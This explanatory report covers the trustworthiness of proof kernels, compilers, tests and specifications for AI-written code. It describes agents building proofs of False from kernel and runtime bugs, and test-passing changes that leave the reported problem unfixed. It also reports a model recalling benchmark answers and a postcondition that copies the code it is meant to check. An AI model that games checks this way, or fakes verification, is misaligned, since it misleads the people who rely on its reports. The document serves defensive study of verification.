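In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), one of the creators of Isabelle, saw the episode as a reason to doubt independent checkers. He knew of no case where one had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. He compared them to a spare car that you tow everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that it won't start either. He would rather put less in the kernel. Isabelle and HOL Light construct their data types from a few basic principles outside the kernel, so a mistake in that construction can't produce a proof of False.

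Later evidence is more favourable to independent checkers. Soon after the Collatz bug, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a security-specialised AI system to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes a further bug in how the kernel stored which expressions it had found equal, which meant the result of one check could depend on earlier checks. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from this bug, and nanoda rejects both. But the same release fixed a mistake in how the kernel recognises propositions, and nanoda accepted the bogus proof that exploited it.

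A second checker therefore helps only to the extent that its bugs differ from those of the first. Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the Collatz bug too, because its developer had copied that part from the official kernel. A second checker also protects better against accidents than against attackers. A faulty proof is unlikely to trigger bugs in both checkers by chance, but an attacker who knows one bug in each may be able to build a proof that exploits both.

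A better remedy is to prove the checker correct. Even partial attempts have been useful. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that work on verifying its checker had already exposed one soundness bug. In October 2026 Lean began to ship with con-leche, a checker with a finished correctness proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of False unless set theory is inconsistent. Lean's official kernel checked this proof, so the result still depends on that kernel. But a kernel bug would have to let through a mistake in this particular proof, and Claude was not trying to exploit such a bug. Con-leche is also fast enough for regular use, since it checks all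 of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

People used con-leche the following month to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) counts 36 checkers for Lean by December and has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being told to. For a team that gets its proofs from an AI, a kernel bug is therefore a smaller worry than a wrong statement. The team can run several checkers with a single command, but there is no such command for checking whether it stated the right theorem.

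### The compiler and the runtime

A kernel is also a program, so it depends on whatever runs it. Lean's runtime keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make this count overflow. The runtime would then release memory the kernel was still using, which the attacker could exploit to produce a proof of False. Nanoda was safe because it doesn't use Lean's runtime. To guard against such bugs, Breitner had an AI system translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's runtime is very unlikely to exist in Rust's as well.

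Compiled code can also behave differently from the definition that people prove things about. Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a string. If the piece starts extremely far past the end of the string, the logical definition returns the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits found this bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and used it to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The proof used Lean's ordinary evaluator to show that the piece was empty and compiled code to show that it wasn't, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

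The trick needs "native_decide", which tells Lean to run compiled code and trust the answer. This adds the compiler to the trusted base of the proof. Anyone can detect it by listing the axioms a theorem depends on, which will include an extra one. A mathematician can refuse proofs that use it, but that doesn't fully protect a programmer, who still has to run the compiled program. Any verified Lean program that called this function with such a position would have behaved differently from what was proved, even if the proof used no compiled code.

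### What fuzzing found in lean-zip

lean-zip, a Lean version of zlib, shows how these layers affect a real program. Ten AI agents built and proved it with little human guidance. Its main theorem, that decompression recovers any compressed data under a gigabyte, would also hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. The theorem also doesn't cover what the decompressor does with bytes that the compressor never produced. This case matters most for security, since an attacker won't use lean-zip to make a malicious file.

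The one-gigabyte limit is there because Claude needed some bound to complete the proof, not because of the zlib format. De Moura expects that a human engineer would have eliminated it. A later version of the theorem, on Lean's website, lets the caller choose the limit.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code had proofs and give up early, then told it to look for faults. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including compression, decompression and the code that unpacks archives. It also wrote 48 malicious files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory fault in the proved code, but it found one in Lean's runtime and a crash in a part of lean-zip that had no proofs.

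The runtime fault is an integer overflow. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + n bytes of memory, using the extra 24 for its own records. On a 64-bit machine, that sum wraps around to 0 when it reaches 2^64. If n is 2^64 − 1, the runtime therefore allocates only 23 bytes, then reads up to 2^64 − 1 bytes from a file into them. A malicious 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to that point, so it affected any Lean program that passed a large enough number to the same function.

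The crash happens in the archive parser, which reads ZIP file headers. Each header lists the size of the compressed data, and the parser tries to allocate that much memory without checking that the file is that big. A tiny file whose header lists a size of several exabytes therefore makes the program run out of memory and stop. The standard unzip program compares the two sizes first. The same check in lean-zip would also have blocked the malicious file that triggers the runtime overflow.

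The result for the proved code is impressive because C libraries for the same format have had memory bugs for decades, but the round-trip theorem explains only part of it. Lean manages memory itself and normally prevents a program from reading outside an array, so even Lean code without proofs should have few memory bugs. Fuzzing was also a weak test of whether the output was correct.

### Unproved code next to proved code

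Other verified software has had the same pattern of faults. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and looked for results that disagreed. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in compilers, including GCC and LLVM. In the verified compiler CompCert, they found mistakes in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes, although they spent about six years of processor time looking.

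They also found a fault in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. A PowerPC instruction has 16 bits for a memory offset, which allows values from −32,768 to 32,767. The model left out this limit, so the compiler could produce an offset of −44,432 without contradicting its proof. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary code, rejected the result, so compilation failed instead of producing a wrong program.

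In 2017 Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang, Xi Wang and Arvind Krishnamurthy examined three verified distributed systems, which have to keep several computers consistent even when messages arrive late or get lost. They found 16 bugs by testing and reading the code. Eleven were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some of the bugs could crash a server or return wrong results to clients. The researchers found no mistakes in the verified protocols, which are very hard to get right by hand.

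Since the bugs clustered where verified and unverified code met, the team built a toolkit for testing those boundaries, and it could detect 13 of the 16. This suggests that an easy way to use a proof is to move testing effort to the parts it doesn't cover.

### Verified cryptography with unchecked proofs

Cryptographic libraries were among the first software to use formal verification seriously, because a small mistake can expose everyone's messages. Cryspen, a company founded by verification researchers, maintains one called libcrux. In late 2025 its developers fixed a fault in an unverified part of the library, which substitutes for a processor instruction that some ARM chips lack. The substitute passed the wrong arguments, producing incorrect shared keys and invalid signatures, according to GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025).

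In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) accuses Cryspen, under the name CE Labs, of giving false assurance. The paper's final version lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine are in unverified code. One is a 32-bit message counter that returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The encryption then reuses a number that must never repeat, which may let an attacker read or forge messages.

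Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, answered an early version of the criticism in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He agreed that verified libraries have bugs, but said most of them are in the unverified parts. His evidence is HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. It has about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and 1,800 lines of hand-maintained support code. In nine years the developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the support code, which makes up little more than 1% of the total. He added that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

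Kobeissi's company responded with three, in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). All of them concern ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that should withstand quantum computers. One step of ML-KEM expands a d-bit number x to a number below 3,329. The standard requires this calculation, rounded down:

*(3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d*

The specification in libcrux added 1,664 instead of 2^(d−1), apparently because its author copied the constant from the formula for the reverse step. For d = 4 and x = 0, the correct answer is 8/16, which rounds down to 0, but the specification gives 1,664/16 = 104. Another part of the specification left out a necessary transformation. The remaining fault was a lemma claiming that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in one bit.

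F*, the verification language Cryspen uses, should have rejected the false lemma, but it never checked it. By default, the build settings skipped slow proofs and accepted them as if they had passed. Symbolic Software found no automated process in the project that turned on the full check. The proof that would have exposed the wrong constant was also on a list of proofs to accept unchecked. Yet the project's documentation marked these parts as verified, and Bhargavan had written that all the code must be verified again before any change is merged.

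In all three cases the running code was right and only the specification or the proof was wrong, so the mistakes did not harm users. Bhargavan's claim could be defended on the grounds that nobody had really verified this code, but that makes the documentation worse, because it told users that someone had. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, and attributes the differences between the two projects to how clearly they document what they have proved and whether they run the proofs automatically. Generated code will make both practices more important, because an agent can write a lemma and mark it as verified far faster than a person can find out whether any machine has checked it.

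## What can types and tests settle without a full specification?

Most programs have no formal specification, so nobody can prove that they are correct. Programmers still compile and test them, which checks them against something weaker, such as the rules that a language's designers wrote for every program.

### What types rule out

For security, the most valuable thing a type system can rule out is a memory-safety fault, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, such as past the end of a buffer or after releasing the memory. C and C++ compilers accept many programs that do this. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that could use a piece after its owner has released it. The compiler often can't tell in advance whether a position lies inside a buffer, so it adds a check that stops the program if it doesn't. The program may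 still crash, but it won't leak or corrupt the data next to the buffer. The ownership rules also prevent two threads from changing the same data without coordination, however the processor interleaves them.

These guarantees cover every run, and the programmer writes no specification to get them. But they don't concern the program's purpose.

Google has been writing new parts of Android in Rust while leaving most of the old C and C++ in place. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Their share of all new vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to under 20% in 2025, according to Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025). Leaving the old code alone was sensible because old C++ tends to have far fewer vulnerabilities than new C++.

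*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for C and C++ is close to 1,000 per million. One vulnerability is too few to estimate the Rust rate precisely, but if the true rate were as high as one per million lines, a thousandth of the C and C++ rate, there would be only a 4% chance of finding so few. A stronger objection is that people have had less time to find vulnerabilities in the Rust code, but about 5,000 would have to be undiscovered for its rate to match that of C and C++.

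The one fault was a buffer overflow in an image library, and Google fixed it before release. It was in "unsafe" Rust, where the programmer is responsible for some of the rules. About 4% of Android's Rust is in unsafe blocks, since an operating system has to deal directly with hardware and older C code. A reviewer concerned about memory safety can therefore concentrate on roughly 200,000 of the 5 million lines.

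Rust also seems to save reviewers time on everything else. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spend about 25% less time in review. Google rolls back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the same engineers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, but they may choose Rust for different kinds of work.

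A compiler normally checks code after it is written. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) applies the type rules while a language model is still writing. The model produces code one token, or short piece of text, at a time. Before accepting a token, the software checks whether any continuation could still make the program well typed. If none could, it sets that token's probability to zero and draws another. In one case, CodeLlama began to pass a number to a TypeScript function that expects text. The software blocked that option, and the model wrote code that converted the number to text first.

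On two sets of short programming problems, this removed about 75% and 52% of compilation errors. But the share of programs passing their unit tests rose by only a relative 3.5% on average. For Google's Gemma 2 27B on the first set, compilation errors fell from 15 to 2, while the pass rate rose from 69.5% to 71.2%. Nearly 29% of its programs still failed, and almost all of those were well typed. The models were small, with at most 34 billion parameters. Stronger ones may make fewer type errors on such easy problems, which would leave even less for the method to fix.

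Another of their examples shows why the gain was so small. A model wrote a function to find a number's largest divisor below the number itself. The loop was correct, but for some inputs, such as negative numbers, the function ended without returning anything. The type rules required it to return a number in every case, so the model added "return 1", although "return 7" would also have passed the type check.

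### What a passing test suite supports

Tests can detect a wrong number, but only on the inputs that somebody tries. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of all inputs, and a tester draws n inputs at random. The chance that the program passes every test is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

*n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three": after n random tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 10,000 tests, the limit is 0.03%. A service that handles 10 million requests a day could still fail on 3,000 of them. To support a claim of less than one failure in a billion, the tester would need 3 billion tests.

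The rule holds only if the program's inputs in use are drawn the same way as the test inputs. If we test the sorting function that deletes repeated values on lists of ten 32-bit integers, with every integer equally likely, only about one list in 95 million will contain a repeat. So 10,000 tests would almost certainly miss the bug, even if they counted every value. But if a company uses the function to sort ages, and ages from 0 to 99 are equally likely, 37% of lists of ten will contain a repeat. The function would fail on all of these, so its failure rate would be more than a thousand times the 0.03% limit, which was correct for the test lists.

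An attacker who finds the one list in 95 million that breaks a program can send it every time. Random testing is therefore much better evidence about accidental failures than about attacks, whereas the guarantee from a type system or a proof doesn't depend on how likely an input is. The rule of three doesn't apply to the usual suite of hand-picked examples, because they aren't a random sample. They may still be more useful than thousands of random tests if their author knows where similar programs tend to fail.

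### Substitutes for a specification

A random test also needs a test oracle, a way to tell whether the output is correct, and nobody can write down the expected answers for millions of generated inputs. The easiest substitute is a rule that applies to nearly any program, such as the "never crash" rule that fuzzers check. Many programs also have pairs of operations that should undo each other, so a tester can save a document, load it again and look for differences. If another program already does the same job, the tester can run both and compare the results, which is how Csmith is used to test C compilers.

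Amazon Web Services (AWS) tests Cedar in all of these ways. Cedar is a language for writing policies about who may do what in an application. One policy might permit people to edit their own task lists, while another forbids interns from creating lists. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe writing its main components twice. The version customers use had about 15,700 lines of Rust. The other, a simple model, had about 1,700 lines of Lean and left out the parser that reads the policy text. They proved theorems about the model, including that a "forbid" policy always overrides a "permit" policy. Then they generated millions of policies and requests and compared how the two versions handled them.

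The proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing found 21 more:

| Rule tested | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Rust and Lean make the same decision about a request | 6 |
| Rust and Lean agree on whether a policy is valid | 4 |
| Printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy | 6 |
| Reformatting a policy doesn't change it | 2 |
| A policy accepted as valid never causes a type error | 3 |
| The parser never crashes on random bytes | 0 |

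When the two versions disagree, somebody still has to decide which is wrong. In one case the Lean model wrongly rejected a valid way of writing an internet address. Another disagreement, over how to measure the length of a string, raised a question about the specification itself. A string's length in bytes can differ from its length in visible characters, and the team concluded that the feature would confuse users and dropped it.

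Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed. Three were in functions that no test called, and three involved malformed input, which most of their generators never produced. One of these made the parser crash, although the team was fuzzing the parser for crashes. Random bytes presumably don't look enough like a policy to reach the faulty code. The generators never produced an input that triggered the remaining three bugs. One of those made the validator run forever, and the team discovered it only because they had to prove in Lean that the validator always stops.

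Better generators make tests more useful. In a typical run, more than a third of the conditions one generator produced were just "true" or "false", so the tests containing them exercised very little of the code. A new generator reduced that share to about a tenth.

By 2026 AWS was running about 100 million comparisons a night, according to *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026), and it releases a version of Cedar only once the two programs agree. The rule of three would put the rate of disagreement below 3 in 100 million, but that is only a rough guide because Cedar's fuzzer steers towards code it hasn't yet run instead of drawing inputs independently. In 2024 Disselkoen and colleagues considered the tools for proving Rust code correct too limited for Cedar. That objection has weakened since Claude used Verus to verify a Python interpreter in Rust. But comparison still lets programmers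 rewrite the Rust for speed without repairing any proofs.

Where no reference program exists, a language model can propose properties to test. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, built at Anthropic, that reads a Python package's code, documentation and comments and infers properties the code should have. It then writes property-based tests with the Hypothesis library. If a test fails, the agent considers whether the test or the code is at fault, and reports a bug only if it concludes that the code is.

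The agent, using Claude Opus 4.1, produced 984 bug reports on 100 packages. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of the reports and judged that 56% described real bugs and 32% described real bugs worth reporting to the maintainers. If 56% held for all the reports, about 550 would describe real bugs. The true number is probably lower, because the sample excluded the fifth of the reports that Claude had graded lowest. When Claude ranked the reports using better criteria, 18 of the 21 with the top score described real bugs.

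One real bug was in NumPy, the main Python library for numerical work, where a function that draws random numbers from a distribution with only positive values sometimes returned negative ones. Another was in a package for AWS, where a function that was supposed to split a dictionary into chunks returned the first chunk repeatedly. The agent caught the second bug by putting the chunks back together and comparing the result with the original dictionary.

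The agent cost $5.56 per report, or about $10 per real bug, not counting the time people spent checking the reports. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a later phase in which Anthropic paid three experts to review the most serious candidates. The review took an average of an hour per bug, so it cost far more than the testing.

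A failing test saves the reviewer some work. Anyone can run it and see the negative number, so people only have to agree on what the code should do, though that can be hard. The agent tested whether a function for calculating the date of Easter always returns a Sunday, and found years in which it doesn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can give the date in the older Julian calendar. The two researchers who graded the 50 reports also disagreed often at first. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

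### Passing the tests and fixing the problem

Coding benchmarks can show how far a test suite differs from what people wanted, because researchers have gone back and examined the tests. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, was for a time the standard benchmark. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code as it was before the fix. Hidden tests taken from the human programmer's fix then determine whether the model's change counts as correct.

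OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that were not in the description. One suite imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed before the tests began. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One problem described a single fault in a function, but the tests checked for all three faults that the human fix had corrected.

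Correct programs failed because the tests described one programmer's solution instead of the problem. The 138 problems were selected for difficulty, but the flawed ones among them make up 16% of the whole benchmark. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed problems could account for most of the unsolved ones. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. Its current page, *SWE-bench Verified*, labels the benchmark "Flawed".

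OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A model's score could therefore go up because it had read more of the projects' history, even if it hadn't become better at programming.

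OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Some have the opposite fault, with tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers picked this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while OpenAI's automated review found it in only 4.1%.

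Even a sound test suite leaves out much of what maintainers care about. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

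That figure accounts for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided every model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. The benchmark's scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than these adjusted approval rates.

Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the change broke other code or passed the tests without fixing the reported problem. The opposite error, where the tests reject a valid fix, was rare. The maintainers found only one case among 27 problems where a model's change had failed the tests. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, which looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing.

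METR notes that the models had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after the first review. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The result is therefore better evidence about the tests than about the limits of models. A team that accepted every change that passed the tests would have merged a lot of code that its maintainers didn't want.

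*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to build a benchmark around the maintainers' decision itself. Cognition worked with more than 20 open-source developers, who spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote down what would make them refuse a change. A solution that fails any of these "blocking" criteria scores zero.

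Ordinary tests check whether the program behaves correctly, and other mechanical checks cover what tests usually leave out. One check limits which files the model may change and by how much. Another runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code and requires them to fail. This catches tests that would pass whatever the code did, but it isn't strict, because a test that merely calls a newly added function will also fail on the old code. Lu and colleagues have no mechanical rule for readability and design, so they use a language model to judge both.

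In one task, the model has to add a function, LOG_WARNING, and use it for every warning the program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly to where LOG_WARNING currently sends its output. The user sees the same text as if every line had gone through LOG_WARNING, so neither a test nor a proof about the output could distinguish the two versions. But if somebody later changes LOG_WARNING to send warnings elsewhere, the first line of a long warning will go to the new place and the rest to the old one. The maintainer made using LOG_WARNING for the whole warning a blocking criterion.

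Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria than the previous version, and it puts more emphasis on requirements that a model should be able to infer. For example, if the request describes a bug in one piece of code and a similar piece nearby has the same bug, the model should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in Cognition's comparison, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. These scores are weighted, so they don't mean that maintainers would accept that percentage of the changes. Cognition says models have become very good at following long, careful specifications but struggle more with unstated constraints.

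The maintainers' decisions aren't a perfect standard either. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Closer review often turned up subtle cases the merged code handled wrongly, and in one project an automated audit found a security vulnerability the maintainers had let through.

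## Where do specifications come from, and when is there none?

Every mechanical check compares code with a written specification, even if that is only the rule that programs shouldn't crash. How much of the specification already exists depends on the code. Someone implementing a file format can download a precise description of it, while someone building a website for a client may have only two sentences in an email.

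### Standards, older programs and universal rules

A public standard is the easiest source for a specification. Under RFC 1950, the zlib standard, the first two bytes of a compressed stream, read as one number, must be a multiple of 31. Many zlib streams start with the bytes 120 and 156, which make 120 × 256 + 156 = 30,876, or 31 × 996. Two people who separately translate this rule into logic should arrive at the same specification.

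A specification based on a standard can still contain a mistake, as libcrux's did when its author got a constant wrong. The standard may also leave out something important. RFC 1950 sets no limit on the size of the decompressed data, and the usual compression method can shrink a long run of zeros about a thousandfold. A correct decompressor can therefore turn a one-megabyte upload into a gigabyte and exhaust a server's memory.

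*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes 3DGen, a system in which AI agents translate such standards from English into a small language for describing binary formats. A verified compiler then generates a C or Rust parser from the description, so nobody has to prove that the two match. The system has produced parsers for 20 network formats. However, any mistake in the translation carries over into the parser.

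When programmers replace an old program, they can use it as the specification for the new one. The old program defines the behavior for every input, including undocumented cases. It also has bugs, and somebody must decide which to keep, since users may depend on a few.

A prover usually needs a formal model of the old program, and that model can be wrong too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post from the company Runtime Verification, describes how researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that uses the Raft algorithm to keep several computers in agreement. Claude returned more or less the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. A model of another system, ZooKeeper, stored the votes a server received in a set, which keeps old votes, while the real code overwrites them. Across the leading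 language models, such specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real code.

Rules that apply to all code leave out what a program is for, and they are occasionally wrong. A database that detects corruption in its own files should probably stop at once, but doing so would violate the "never crash" rule.

### Policies and wishes

Organisations write down many rules for people that programs later have to enforce. Suppose a hospital's policy is that doctors may read the records of their own patients. A programmer might state it like this:

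*A user may read a record if and only if the user is a doctor and the record's patient is assigned to that user.*

If the programmer writes "only if" by mistake, a program that refuses everybody meets the specification. The correct version can also fail. It locks out the emergency doctor who has never met the patient, because whoever wrote the policy didn't think of that case or assumed that people would use common sense. If nobody updates the list of assignments when a patient changes doctors, the old doctor keeps access, as specified. The specification also covers only reading records, so a search page could still show any employee how many patients called Smith have HIV.

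Specifications are hardest to get from a user who hasn't fully decided what they want. Lahiri's example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. The user may not have noticed the ambiguity.

Lahiri's postcondition for the second reading requires the result to contain every number that occurs exactly once in the input, and no other numbers. This rules out [1, 2, 3, 4], but it accepts [1, 3, 4, 4], which has a duplicate, and [4, 3, 1], which changes the original order. The user would surely object to the duplicate but might not mind the changed order. If an expert on specifications can leave such a gap in a two-line example, models and ordinary programmers will leave many of them.

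### From ordinary language to logic

The simplest way to get a specification from a model is to give it a function's description and the names and types of its inputs and outputs, then ask for a precondition and a postcondition. Agents can also revise their drafts. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave agents problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Each problem came with two empty functions to fill in, one to decide whether an input is valid and the other to decide whether an output is correct for that input. The agents could read the Verus documentation, try their drafts on three sample cases and correct them, with a limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem.

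Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested whether seeing the code helps a model write specifications, using three models and 500 correct C programs. The verifier accepted 23% of the programs when the model had written the specification from the code alone, 18% when it had seen the code and the requirement, and 9% when it had seen the requirement and only the function's first line.

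But acceptance is a poor measure of a specification, as one of their examples shows. The task is to count the cells in a diamond of order n. The diamond of order 1 is a single cell, and each larger one adds all the cells that share a side with the one before. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1, which is correct. From the code alone, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the postcondition, and the verifier accepted the program immediately, having compared a formula with itself. Given the requirement as well, the model described how the diamond grows:

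*r(1) = 1, and r(n) = r(n − 1) + 4(n − 1) for n ≥ 2*

This gives 1, 5, 13 and so on, the same numbers as the formula. Showing that they always agree takes a proof by induction, which the verifier couldn't find by itself, so the attempt counted as a failure. Yet the second specification is far more useful, because a description of the growing diamond would have exposed an error in the program's formula. If the specification had simply copied the wrong formula, the program would have passed just as easily.

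### Testing a specification

A specification can be wrong, so it needs its own tests. It should accept outputs known to be correct and reject altered ones. Some programs should satisfy it, and others should violate it. Researchers call the first two properties "soundness" and "completeness", but Lahiri uses the terms the opposite way from Agarwal and colleagues. It is clearer to call a specification too strong if it rejects a correct output and too weak if it accepts an incorrect one.

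Lahiri gives an example of one that is true but too weak. GPT-4 wrote this postcondition for a function that finds the common elements of two lists, a and b:

*Every element of the result is in both a and b, and no element occurs twice in the result.*

For a = [1, 2, 3] and b = [2, 3, 4], the right answer is [2, 3], which the postcondition accepts. It rejects [2, 3, 4] because 4 isn't in a, and [2, 2, 3] because 2 is repeated. But it accepts [2], which is missing the 3. In total it accepts five lists: [2, 3], [3, 2], [2], [3] and the empty list. A function that always returns the empty list would satisfy it for any a and b.

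Requiring that an element be in the result *exactly when* it is in both lists fixes the postcondition, so that it accepts only [2, 3] and [3, 2]. Expert reviewers had labelled the original postcondition "strong", but Lahiri found the gap by automatically testing it on altered outputs.

Good altered outputs resemble mistakes that programmers make. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, produce them by changing an operator in a correct program, running the result and keeping the cases where the answer changes. Agarwal and colleagues collect them from Codeforces, where contestants can "hack" a rival's program by finding an input that breaks it. The specification must reject that input when paired with the program's wrong answer. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a specification that accepted everything it should for 77% of the problems, but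 requiring the specification to also reject everything it should lowered the share to 58%.

Running such tests isn't straightforward, because a condition that begins "for all x" isn't ordinary code. Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus to compile many of these conditions into Rust and run them on particular cases. Yang and colleagues instead ask a model to prove in Rocq that the specification accepts the case. *VERINA* (2025), a Lean benchmark by Ye and colleagues, combines proofs with random testing.

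A verifier can also look for specifications that are empty of content. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, ask Verus to prove that a precondition is always false or that a postcondition is always true. If either proof succeeds, any program at all would satisfy the specification. Tolmach and Klaus give a case of the first kind, in which a model translated a calculation starting from 3^x = 5 and declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies that equation, so the false conclusion that 3^(x+2) = 51 became provable. (The right value is 45.)

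If an expert has already written a reference specification, the verifier can compare the generated postcondition, Q, with the reference postcondition, Q₀. Q is at least as strong as Q₀ if Q implies Q₀, and at least as weak if Q₀ implies Q. Wang, Jiang and colleagues describe a function that should return a shortest list from a collection. The generated postcondition required only that the result be as short as the shortest list. For a collection of [1, 2] and [3], it accepts [9], which isn't in the collection, so Q doesn't imply Q₀. If the verifier fails to prove an implication, the implication may still hold.

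### How often models get it right

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), Endres and colleagues used language models to turn comments in large Java projects into postconditions that are checked as the code runs. These postconditions caught 64 real bugs from the projects' history, about one in eight of the bugs in the test set.

Later benchmarks ask for complete specifications, and their results differ enormously.

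| Benchmark | Model | Success | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, 2025 | best of several | 2% | a proof that it is equivalent to the reference |
| CLEVER, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | the same |
| CLEVER, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | a defensible reading of the description, in the agents' judgement |
| VERINA, 2025 | o4-mini | 51% | proofs and tests on good and bad cases |
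| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | proofs for every good case, and none for a bad one |
| Agarwal and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | running it on good and bad cases |

Much of the spread in these figures comes from how they were measured. In Yang and colleagues' study, 46 of Gemini's 164 specifications passed, or 28%. But when Gemini tried to prove that specifications written by experts accepted every good case, it succeeded for only 50 of 164. Gemini may therefore have written many more correct specifications than the 46 that passed, but failed to prove them correct.

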